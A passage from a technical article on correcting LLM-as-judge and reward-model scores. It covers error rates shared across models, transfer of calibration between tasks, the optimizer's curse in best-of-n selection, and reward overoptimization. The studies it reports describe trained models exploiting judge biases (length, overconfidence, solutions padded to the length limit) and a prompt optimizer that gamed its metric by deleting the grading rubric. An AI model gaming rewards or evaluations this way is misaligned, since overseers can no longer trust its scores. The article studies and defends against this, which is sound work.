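The real-data test used two small, older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four subjects from MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. A third of the questions were used for calibration. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only the labels for Qwen's outputs, as if Gemma were a new model and there were no budget to label its outputs.

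The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last two columns use labels from both models.

| Subject | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction | Separate Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Math | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
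| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The judge, Mistral, passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction divided the raw gap of −12.7 by Mistral's J on Qwen, 0.38, which gives −33. The shared estimate also had the wrong sign with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, at −21.8.

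Using separate error rates for each model removed most of this bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. It ran from −64 to +53 points because Mistral's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09.

PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. But it overstated Gemma's lead threefold, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value. The main cause seems to have been an unlucky choice of labeled questions. Fiedler's error rates imply that Gemma answered about 81% of those questions correctly and Qwen about 68%, a much bigger lead than on the rest. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labels, so their sampling error carries over into its estimate.

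The math results are more worrying because checking first whether sharing was safe might not have revealed the problem. Mistral's J was 0.40 on Gemma and 0.52 on Qwen, but the interval for the difference included zero, so a developer might have concluded that the error rates were similar enough to share. Using the shared correction still produced a significant deficit for Gemma, although the two models were practically tied. Fiedler's formula predicts that borrowed error rates would put Gemma's math accuracy 5.4 points too low, and the actual error was 7.3 points.

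A raw comparison can also be accurate by accident. In law, the raw gap was almost exactly right because Mistral overrated both models by 39 points, so the errors cancelled. There is no reason to expect it to overrate a third model by the same amount.

### One model under different prompts

A judge's errors can also change when the same models answer under different instructions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and measured how often follow-up prompts led them to invent facts. Rules flagged the inventions and sent ambiguous cases to an AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reference labels came from another model, Mistral Large 3, rather than from people.

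The automatic scorer agreed with the reference on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 responses. But the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

Such differences can make scoring errors look like a real effect. One prompt told the models that the user was confident in their knowledge. On 300 matched cases, the rate of invention was 9.3 points higher with this prompt than with a neutral one, according to the automatic scorer. According to the reference labels, it was only 2.3 points higher, with an interval that included zero.

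Crayton tried correcting a different comparison using error rates measured separately for each prompt, on 48 responses per prompt. The difference was 7.0 points according to the reference and 11.3 according to the automatic scorer. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −15 to +20.

With so few labels, the variation in error rates across the six prompts wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.11). Crayton estimates that it takes about 292 acceptable responses per prompt to detect a ten-point difference in how often the scorer wrongly flags them. So a nonsignificant difference in a small sample, like the one in Fiedler's math data, is little reason to share error rates.

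### Testing each system before reusing a correction

A developer can label a small sample from each new system and check whether the old correction still gives the right average. *Causal Judge Evaluation* provides a procedure for this check.

1. Label a sample of one system's answers and fit an isotonic regression, with or without answer length.
2. Apply the fitted correction to every system's scores and average them.
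3. For each other system, label perhaps 50 to 200 answers and subtract the corrected score from each label. These differences are the residuals.
4. Test whether the mean residual is zero. If it isn't, refit the correction with that system's labels or don't report an absolute score for it.

A system's true average equals its average corrected score plus its mean residual, so the mean residual is the right thing to test. The procedure requires no assumption about why the judge errs.

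The researchers tested the correction on five systems that each answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers, and GPT-5 provided the reference scores. The results therefore show that a cheap model's scores can stand in for an expensive model's, but they provide little evidence about agreement with people.

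The correction fitted on the base system passed the test for three of the other four. It failed for the unhelpful system, where the mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge had scored confusing, low-quality answers much too high, and such answers were rare in the calibration set. The error didn't change the ranking, because the unhelpful system still came last, but that system's reported score would have been far too high.

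Having GPT-5 score every answer would have cost $55. Labeling 5% of the base system's answers and using the cheap judge for everything cost $4.05. At that setting, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of systems correctly. Across all sample sizes and labeling rates, it ranked 94% correctly, compared with 91% for the uncorrected judge. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad system, which is easy to rank. If both methods always got those four right, accuracy on the other six was about 91% for the corrected method and 85% for the uncorrected judge.

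The cost figure leaves out the labels needed to test the other systems, and this omission matters much more when people provide the labels. At $5 a label, the base system's 248 labels would cost about $1,240, and testing the other four systems would cost another $1,000 to $4,000. If each new system needs its own test, much of the saving from a shared correction disappears.

A system can also pass the test and still have a biased score. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 labels has a standard error of 0.02, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 0.056. It would easily catch a shift of 0.31, but developers often compare systems that differ by only a few points, and it could miss a bias of that size. The test also checks only the average residual, so a correction that scores long answers too high and short ones too low can pass.

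Once the labels exist, they should usually be used to correct the estimate as well as to run a pass-or-fail test. Adding the mean residual to the average corrected score gives a PPI estimate based on the recalibrated judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* mentions this repair but recommends refitting the correction instead, because adding a constant fixes only the average.

The test can also reveal self-preference. When GPT-4o mini graded its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065, so the corrected scores overstated its performance by 6.5 points.

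### Why a new task changes what a score means

Recalibrating single scores assumes that the share of right answers stays the same when the model or task changes, which is a different assumption from the one behind Rogan-Gladen. A recalibrated score is the probability that an answer is right given the judge's verdict, and that probability depends on the share of all answers that are right. With the judge in the running example, an answer that passes has an 82% chance of being right on a task where 60% of answers are right, but only a 43% chance where 20% are. Replacing every pass with 0.82 therefore overstates the chance by 39 points on the harder task.

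*Causal Judge Evaluation* measured this weakness on comparisons between chatbot answers. When the share of wins was 30% in the calibration set but 51% in the test set, recalibration gave an estimate 14 points too low, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below one point. When the shares were equal, recalibration was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen. So Rogan-Gladen is safer when the two sets differ only in the share of right answers, and recalibration is more precise when the sets are similar. Neither method is safe if the judge's error rates change with the task.

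### 1,176 transfers between tasks

Afrin and Shihab tested how well recalibration transfers between eight tasks, including math, reading comprehension, summarization and programming. Thirteen judges stated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers fitted a correction on one task, applied it to another, and compared the Brier score of the corrected probabilities with that of the originals. They ran 1,176 transfers, counting every judge, every ordered pair of tasks and a repeat with answers from a second model.

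The table covers the 448 main transfers. "Made worse" is the share of these transfers in which the corrected probabilities had a higher Brier score than the originals.

| Correction | Labels used | Mean Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.41 | – |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old task | 0.36 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old task | 0.27 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.28 | 12% |
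| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 0.24 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasize that 16 labels from the new task reduced the rate of harm from 34% to 9%, but that comparison also switches from Platt scaling to temperature scaling. With the method held fixed, the rate fell from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling and from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling. The new labels help in both cases, but choosing the simpler method matters about as much. Temperature scaling has less to get wrong because it fits only one number and can't copy the old task's overall share of right answers.

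These judges were also poor to begin with. The eight in the main transfers had between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and an average AUROC of only 0.61. Most of the improvement came from removing extreme overconfidence, and even the best correction in the table barely improved on the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would score.

Corrections fitted on another task did more harm to better judges, which had less overconfidence to remove. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers, while a correction fitted to 16 labels from the target task improved their mean Brier score from 0.30 to 0.18. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, a correction from another task worsened the score from 0.23 to 0.28, and one from the target task improved it to 0.18. This result covers one judge with 40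 answers per task, so it only suggests a trend.

### Attempts to do without new labels

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can be guaranteed to adapt a correction successfully to a new task using only unlabeled answers from that task. For example, if the judge gives every answer the same score, the unlabeled data look identical whether 25% or 75% of the answers are right. Any method must therefore return the same probability that an answer is right in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

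An assumption can rule out one of the worlds, but it has to be true. One method that Afrin and Shihab tested infers the share of right answers on the new task from the judge's scores alone. It assumes that the scores for right answers, and for wrong ones, are distributed the same way on both tasks, which is Lee and colleagues' assumption applied to graded scores. The method helped in simulations where the assumption held, but on the real tasks it made 49% of transfers worse and raised the average Brier score.

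Another method gives more weight to old answers that resemble the new ones. It also worked in a simulation designed to suit it, but had no effect on the real transfers. A simple program could usually tell without error which task a question came from, so hardly any of the old answers resembled the new ones.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts that a correction will fail. The correlation between this difference and the change in Brier score was 0.25 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, and both intervals included zero. Measuring the difference requires labels from the new task, which are more useful for fitting a new correction.

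A borrowed correction works better when the judge's original scores are very poor and the tasks are similar. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) transferred corrections between seven sets of human ratings on a five-point scale, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. The researchers measured error with a version of the Brier score extended to ordered ratings. The judge's average error without correction works out to about 1.10. The best borrowed correction, which adjusts the probability the judge gives to each rating, reduced it to 0.73. Fitting the same kind of correction on each set's own labels reduces it to about 0.50.

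A more elaborate correction, a small trained module inside the judge, had a lower error than the simple correction on its own data (0.47) but a higher error after transfer (0.85). The researchers call these results preliminary. In a separate test on three sets of ratings, the simple correction needed only 100 local labels to come within 0.011 of its error with the full training data.

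## What happens when outputs are selected or trained on the corrected score

A correction that is accurate on average across a system's answers can still be wrong for the answers a developer keeps. Developers often have a model write many answers, score them with a judge and use only the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n sampling. That answer is usually both good and overrated by the judge, so the chosen answers are overrated on average even if the judge is unbiased over all answers.

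### The best of 100 answers

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a corrected judge's errors follow the same distribution, independently of quality. The judge's scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 normally distributed values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score among 100 answers averages about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the chosen answer's true quality is on average only half its score, or about 1.8.

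Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula. If the errors have standard deviation σ, a share λ of the variance in scores comes from true quality, and m is the expected maximum of n standard normal values, then

overestimate = σ × √(1 − λ) × m.

Here σ is 1 and λ is 0.5.

| Answers to choose from | Best score | Its true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
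| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Choosing from more answers still improves quality, but the score exaggerates the improvement by a factor of two.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. Even when the estimates of several options' values are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is worth less than its estimate on average. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

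### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian statistics before comparing them with actual results. If quality and error are both normal and independent, and the errors average zero, the adjustment is

expected quality = average quality + λ × (score − average score).

In the example, this halves the best score from 3.5 to 1.8, which is correct.

Some of the usual recalibration methods already make this adjustment. Fitting a straight line to predict human labels from judge scores gives a slope of λ, which shrinks the scores by the right amount. A constant shift doesn't shrink them. Quantile matching divides the scores by 1.41 so that they vary as much as quality does, which lowers the best score to 2.5, still 0.7 too high. All three methods are increasing maps, so they don't change which output scores highest.

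*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested shrinkage on models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. The errors came from having few questions and not from a biased judge, but the same statistics apply. With 16 questions, the best rewrite's measured advantage over the others was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking it by an amount estimated from the loop's own data brought the average to within 0.6 points of the true value.

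### When a few errors are very large

Halving the scores stops working if the judge occasionally makes huge mistakes. Suppose one answer in 100 contains something that confuses the judge, and the judge's error on those answers has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. The table compares each halved score with the average quality of the answers that receive it.

| Score | Halved score | Actual average quality |
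|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

An answer that scores 4 is usually good. A score of 6 or more almost always comes from one of the rare large errors, so an answer that scores 10 is barely better than average.

A flexible curve could learn this pattern, but only about one answer in 360 scores above 6, so a random calibration set of 200 answers would more likely than not contain no such answers. Isotonic regression couldn't learn the pattern even with unlimited labels, because its output never falls as the score rises.

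Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, selecting ever higher scores eventually gives no better quality than choosing at random. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps raising quality. The scores of two small reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

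### Training against a fixed judge

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers that the model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the reward model overrates a certain phrase, the trained model will use it more often, and the calibration set may contain few examples of it.

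*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard early experiment. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label the training data for smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against the small models and measured quality with the gold one. The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

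For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and becomes a loss beyond twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

The shrinkage formula can't explain the fall, because it predicts that quality always rises with the score, though more slowly than the score itself. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the answers move outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that range, but not at ten times the usual length.

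### What replaced length as the exploited feature

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length from its score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small Llama model four times at each of three penalty sizes, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
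| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less often right, which didn't happen when it was trained without the penalty. The penalty didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

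Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* supports the second claim. It found that five reward models' accuracy in choosing the correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

A more careful correction can fail too. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that fits a curve to the relationship between score and length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.04, measured over answers to all prompts together. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons on AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. Choosing answers by the corrected scores lowered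 AlpacaEval win rates in two cases and raised them in two others, and it lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 3.6 points in one case.

*One Bias After Another* instead removes a bias inside the reward model. The method finds the direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and removes that direction from the activations. This reduced biases involving length, expressed uncertainty and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard benchmark. The method had little success with preferences for flattery and for the writing styles of particular models. When Lamparth and colleagues used it in best-of-n sampling, quality improved for four of the five reward models.

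They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. The same corrected reward model can improve one model and damage another, depending on which answers each model was likely to write before training. Of 30 published studies of such corrections, five showed quality falling in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better quality after optimization but didn't check enough other features to rule out a new bias, and 13 didn't measure quality after optimization.

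### A length correction that raised accuracy and then lowered it

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a fixed judge that estimated whether each solution was right. The judge gave longer solutions lower scores even when they were equally correct. The researchers measured this bias separately for right and wrong solutions and subtracted different amounts of it. The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME 2026, a 30-problem maths competition. Before training, the model scored 21.2%.

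| Length correction | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Up to 2,828 tokens | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Up to 3,558 tokens | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| At all lengths | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

Without a correction, the model exploited the judge's preference for short solutions. With the full correction, solutions grew until nearly all hit the length limit, and the model stated its answer 68 times per solution instead of about twice. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

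The peak of 29.2% is subject to the optimizer's curse because it is the best of about 25 measurements during training. Li and colleagues adjust for this, which lowers the peak to 25.7%, still above the adjusted peaks of 21.4% to 22.7% in their more stable runs.

Those stable runs converted the corrected score into a pass or fail. Once a solution passes, a higher score doesn't increase its reward, so training does less to encourage the model to exploit the remaining bias. Solution length stayed within 13% of its starting value in all three runs. With a cutoff but no length correction, solutions became 20% shorter within 100 steps. In the one stable run tested on four benchmarks, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 40.0% to 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for training with correct labels.

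None of these training experiments shows whether people would have preferred the final answers. Gao and colleagues measured quality with another reward model, and the 2026 studies relied mainly on verifiable accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences and found that adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

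A few rounds of revision can be less harmful than training. Zhang and Yang had models revise research proposals for six rounds against a judge and found no moderate or large gains that only that judge recognized. Revision can do much more harm if the judge lacks important information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, and the loss grew with each round. Telling the model to revise, without giving it feedback, resulted in 87%.

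### Fresh labels on current outputs

Labels collected at the start of training don't show how the judge errs on later outputs. In Li and colleagues' pass-or-fail runs, the judge's pass rate was initially 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the share of solutions that were right. After 300 steps, it was about 5 points higher. The judge still ranked solutions as well as before, but the old cutoff had become too lenient.

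In another run, a random half of the solutions got correct labels throughout training. The judge's excess pass rate on the other half ended at 2.6 points, about half as large as without the labels. Final average accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as without them, so the evidence that fresh labels reduce drift is stronger than the evidence that they produce a better model.

The labels were almost free because they came from a program that checks answers. Labeling half of the 1,024 solutions at each of 300 steps takes about 154,000 labels, which would cost roughly $770,000 if human raters were paid $5 per label. Developers who need human labels would have to update the correction from a much smaller sample.

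Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning suggests that periodically retraining the reward model would help, and that the benefit would grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They didn't test this prediction. The formula also implies that retraining doesn't remove the ordinary optimizer's curse, because even with new labels, selection still favours outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores.

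For best-of-n sampling, the labels should come from the chosen answers. The residual test for new systems also works here if the developer applies it to those answers. In the example with 100 candidates, labeling the chosen answers for 50 different prompts would measure the overestimate of 1.8 with a standard error of about 0.1. Labeling 50 random candidates would miss the overestimate, because their average error would be near zero.

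### Penalties for uncertainty

Some scores should be shrunk more than others. In the example with rare large errors, suppose a developer could recognize the answers that confuse the judge. An ordinary answer's score of 3.5 would still shrink to about 1.8, but a confusing answer's score of 10 would shrink to 10/101, or about 0.1. The developer would then pick the ordinary answer, whereas shrinking every score by half would leave the confusing answer ranked first.

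In practice, developers have to estimate the uncertainty, for example from disagreement between several judges. A bias that all the judges share doesn't show up as disagreement, so the penalty misses it.

Hu and Tang tested rules that accept a new instruction only if there is enough evidence that it is better. One rule required the new instruction to win again on a second set of questions, and another used a Bayesian estimate of its true gain. Neither produced better final results than accepting every apparent improvement. One possible reason is that luck has usually raised the current instruction's score as well, so a new one already has to beat an inflated score.

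Developers also commonly penalize a model for moving far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training earlier. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty offers no guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can get a very high average reward by exploiting an extreme error very rarely. Capping the reward prevents this, which is another argument for pass-or-fail rewards.

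### A held-out evaluator

Even if a developer can't stop a model from exploiting the judge, a separate evaluation can show that it happened. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the score that guided the loop exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop reused 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop hadn't used removed the average bias from the reported improvement. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, so 64 questions can't confirm a small gain.

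Testing on new questions doesn't help if the evaluator has the same bias as the judge that guided training. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, checking the trivia answers against the facts revealed the damage, but a second judge that also scored confident answers higher would have missed it. They recommend testing a correction on the outputs that result from using it, with at least two different starting models, and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length.

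The evaluation also has to measure the right thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code closer to the reference ratings. The program replaced the entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The software could then no longer read the judge's output, so it recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 every time. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the average human rating.

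Wahi recommends frozen test cases that the optimizer never uses. These would catch a prompt that had overfit to its examples, but a judge that always gives a 3 could have a low average error on new cases too. Checking whether good code scored higher than bad code would have exposed the failure immediately, because the judge now gave both the same score.

A held-out evaluator also stops being held out once developers use it to choose between versions. If they test 25 versions on the same questions and release the best one, its score is too high for the same reason that the best of 100 answers is overrated. To measure the released version fairly, they need another set of questions that they didn't use to choose it.
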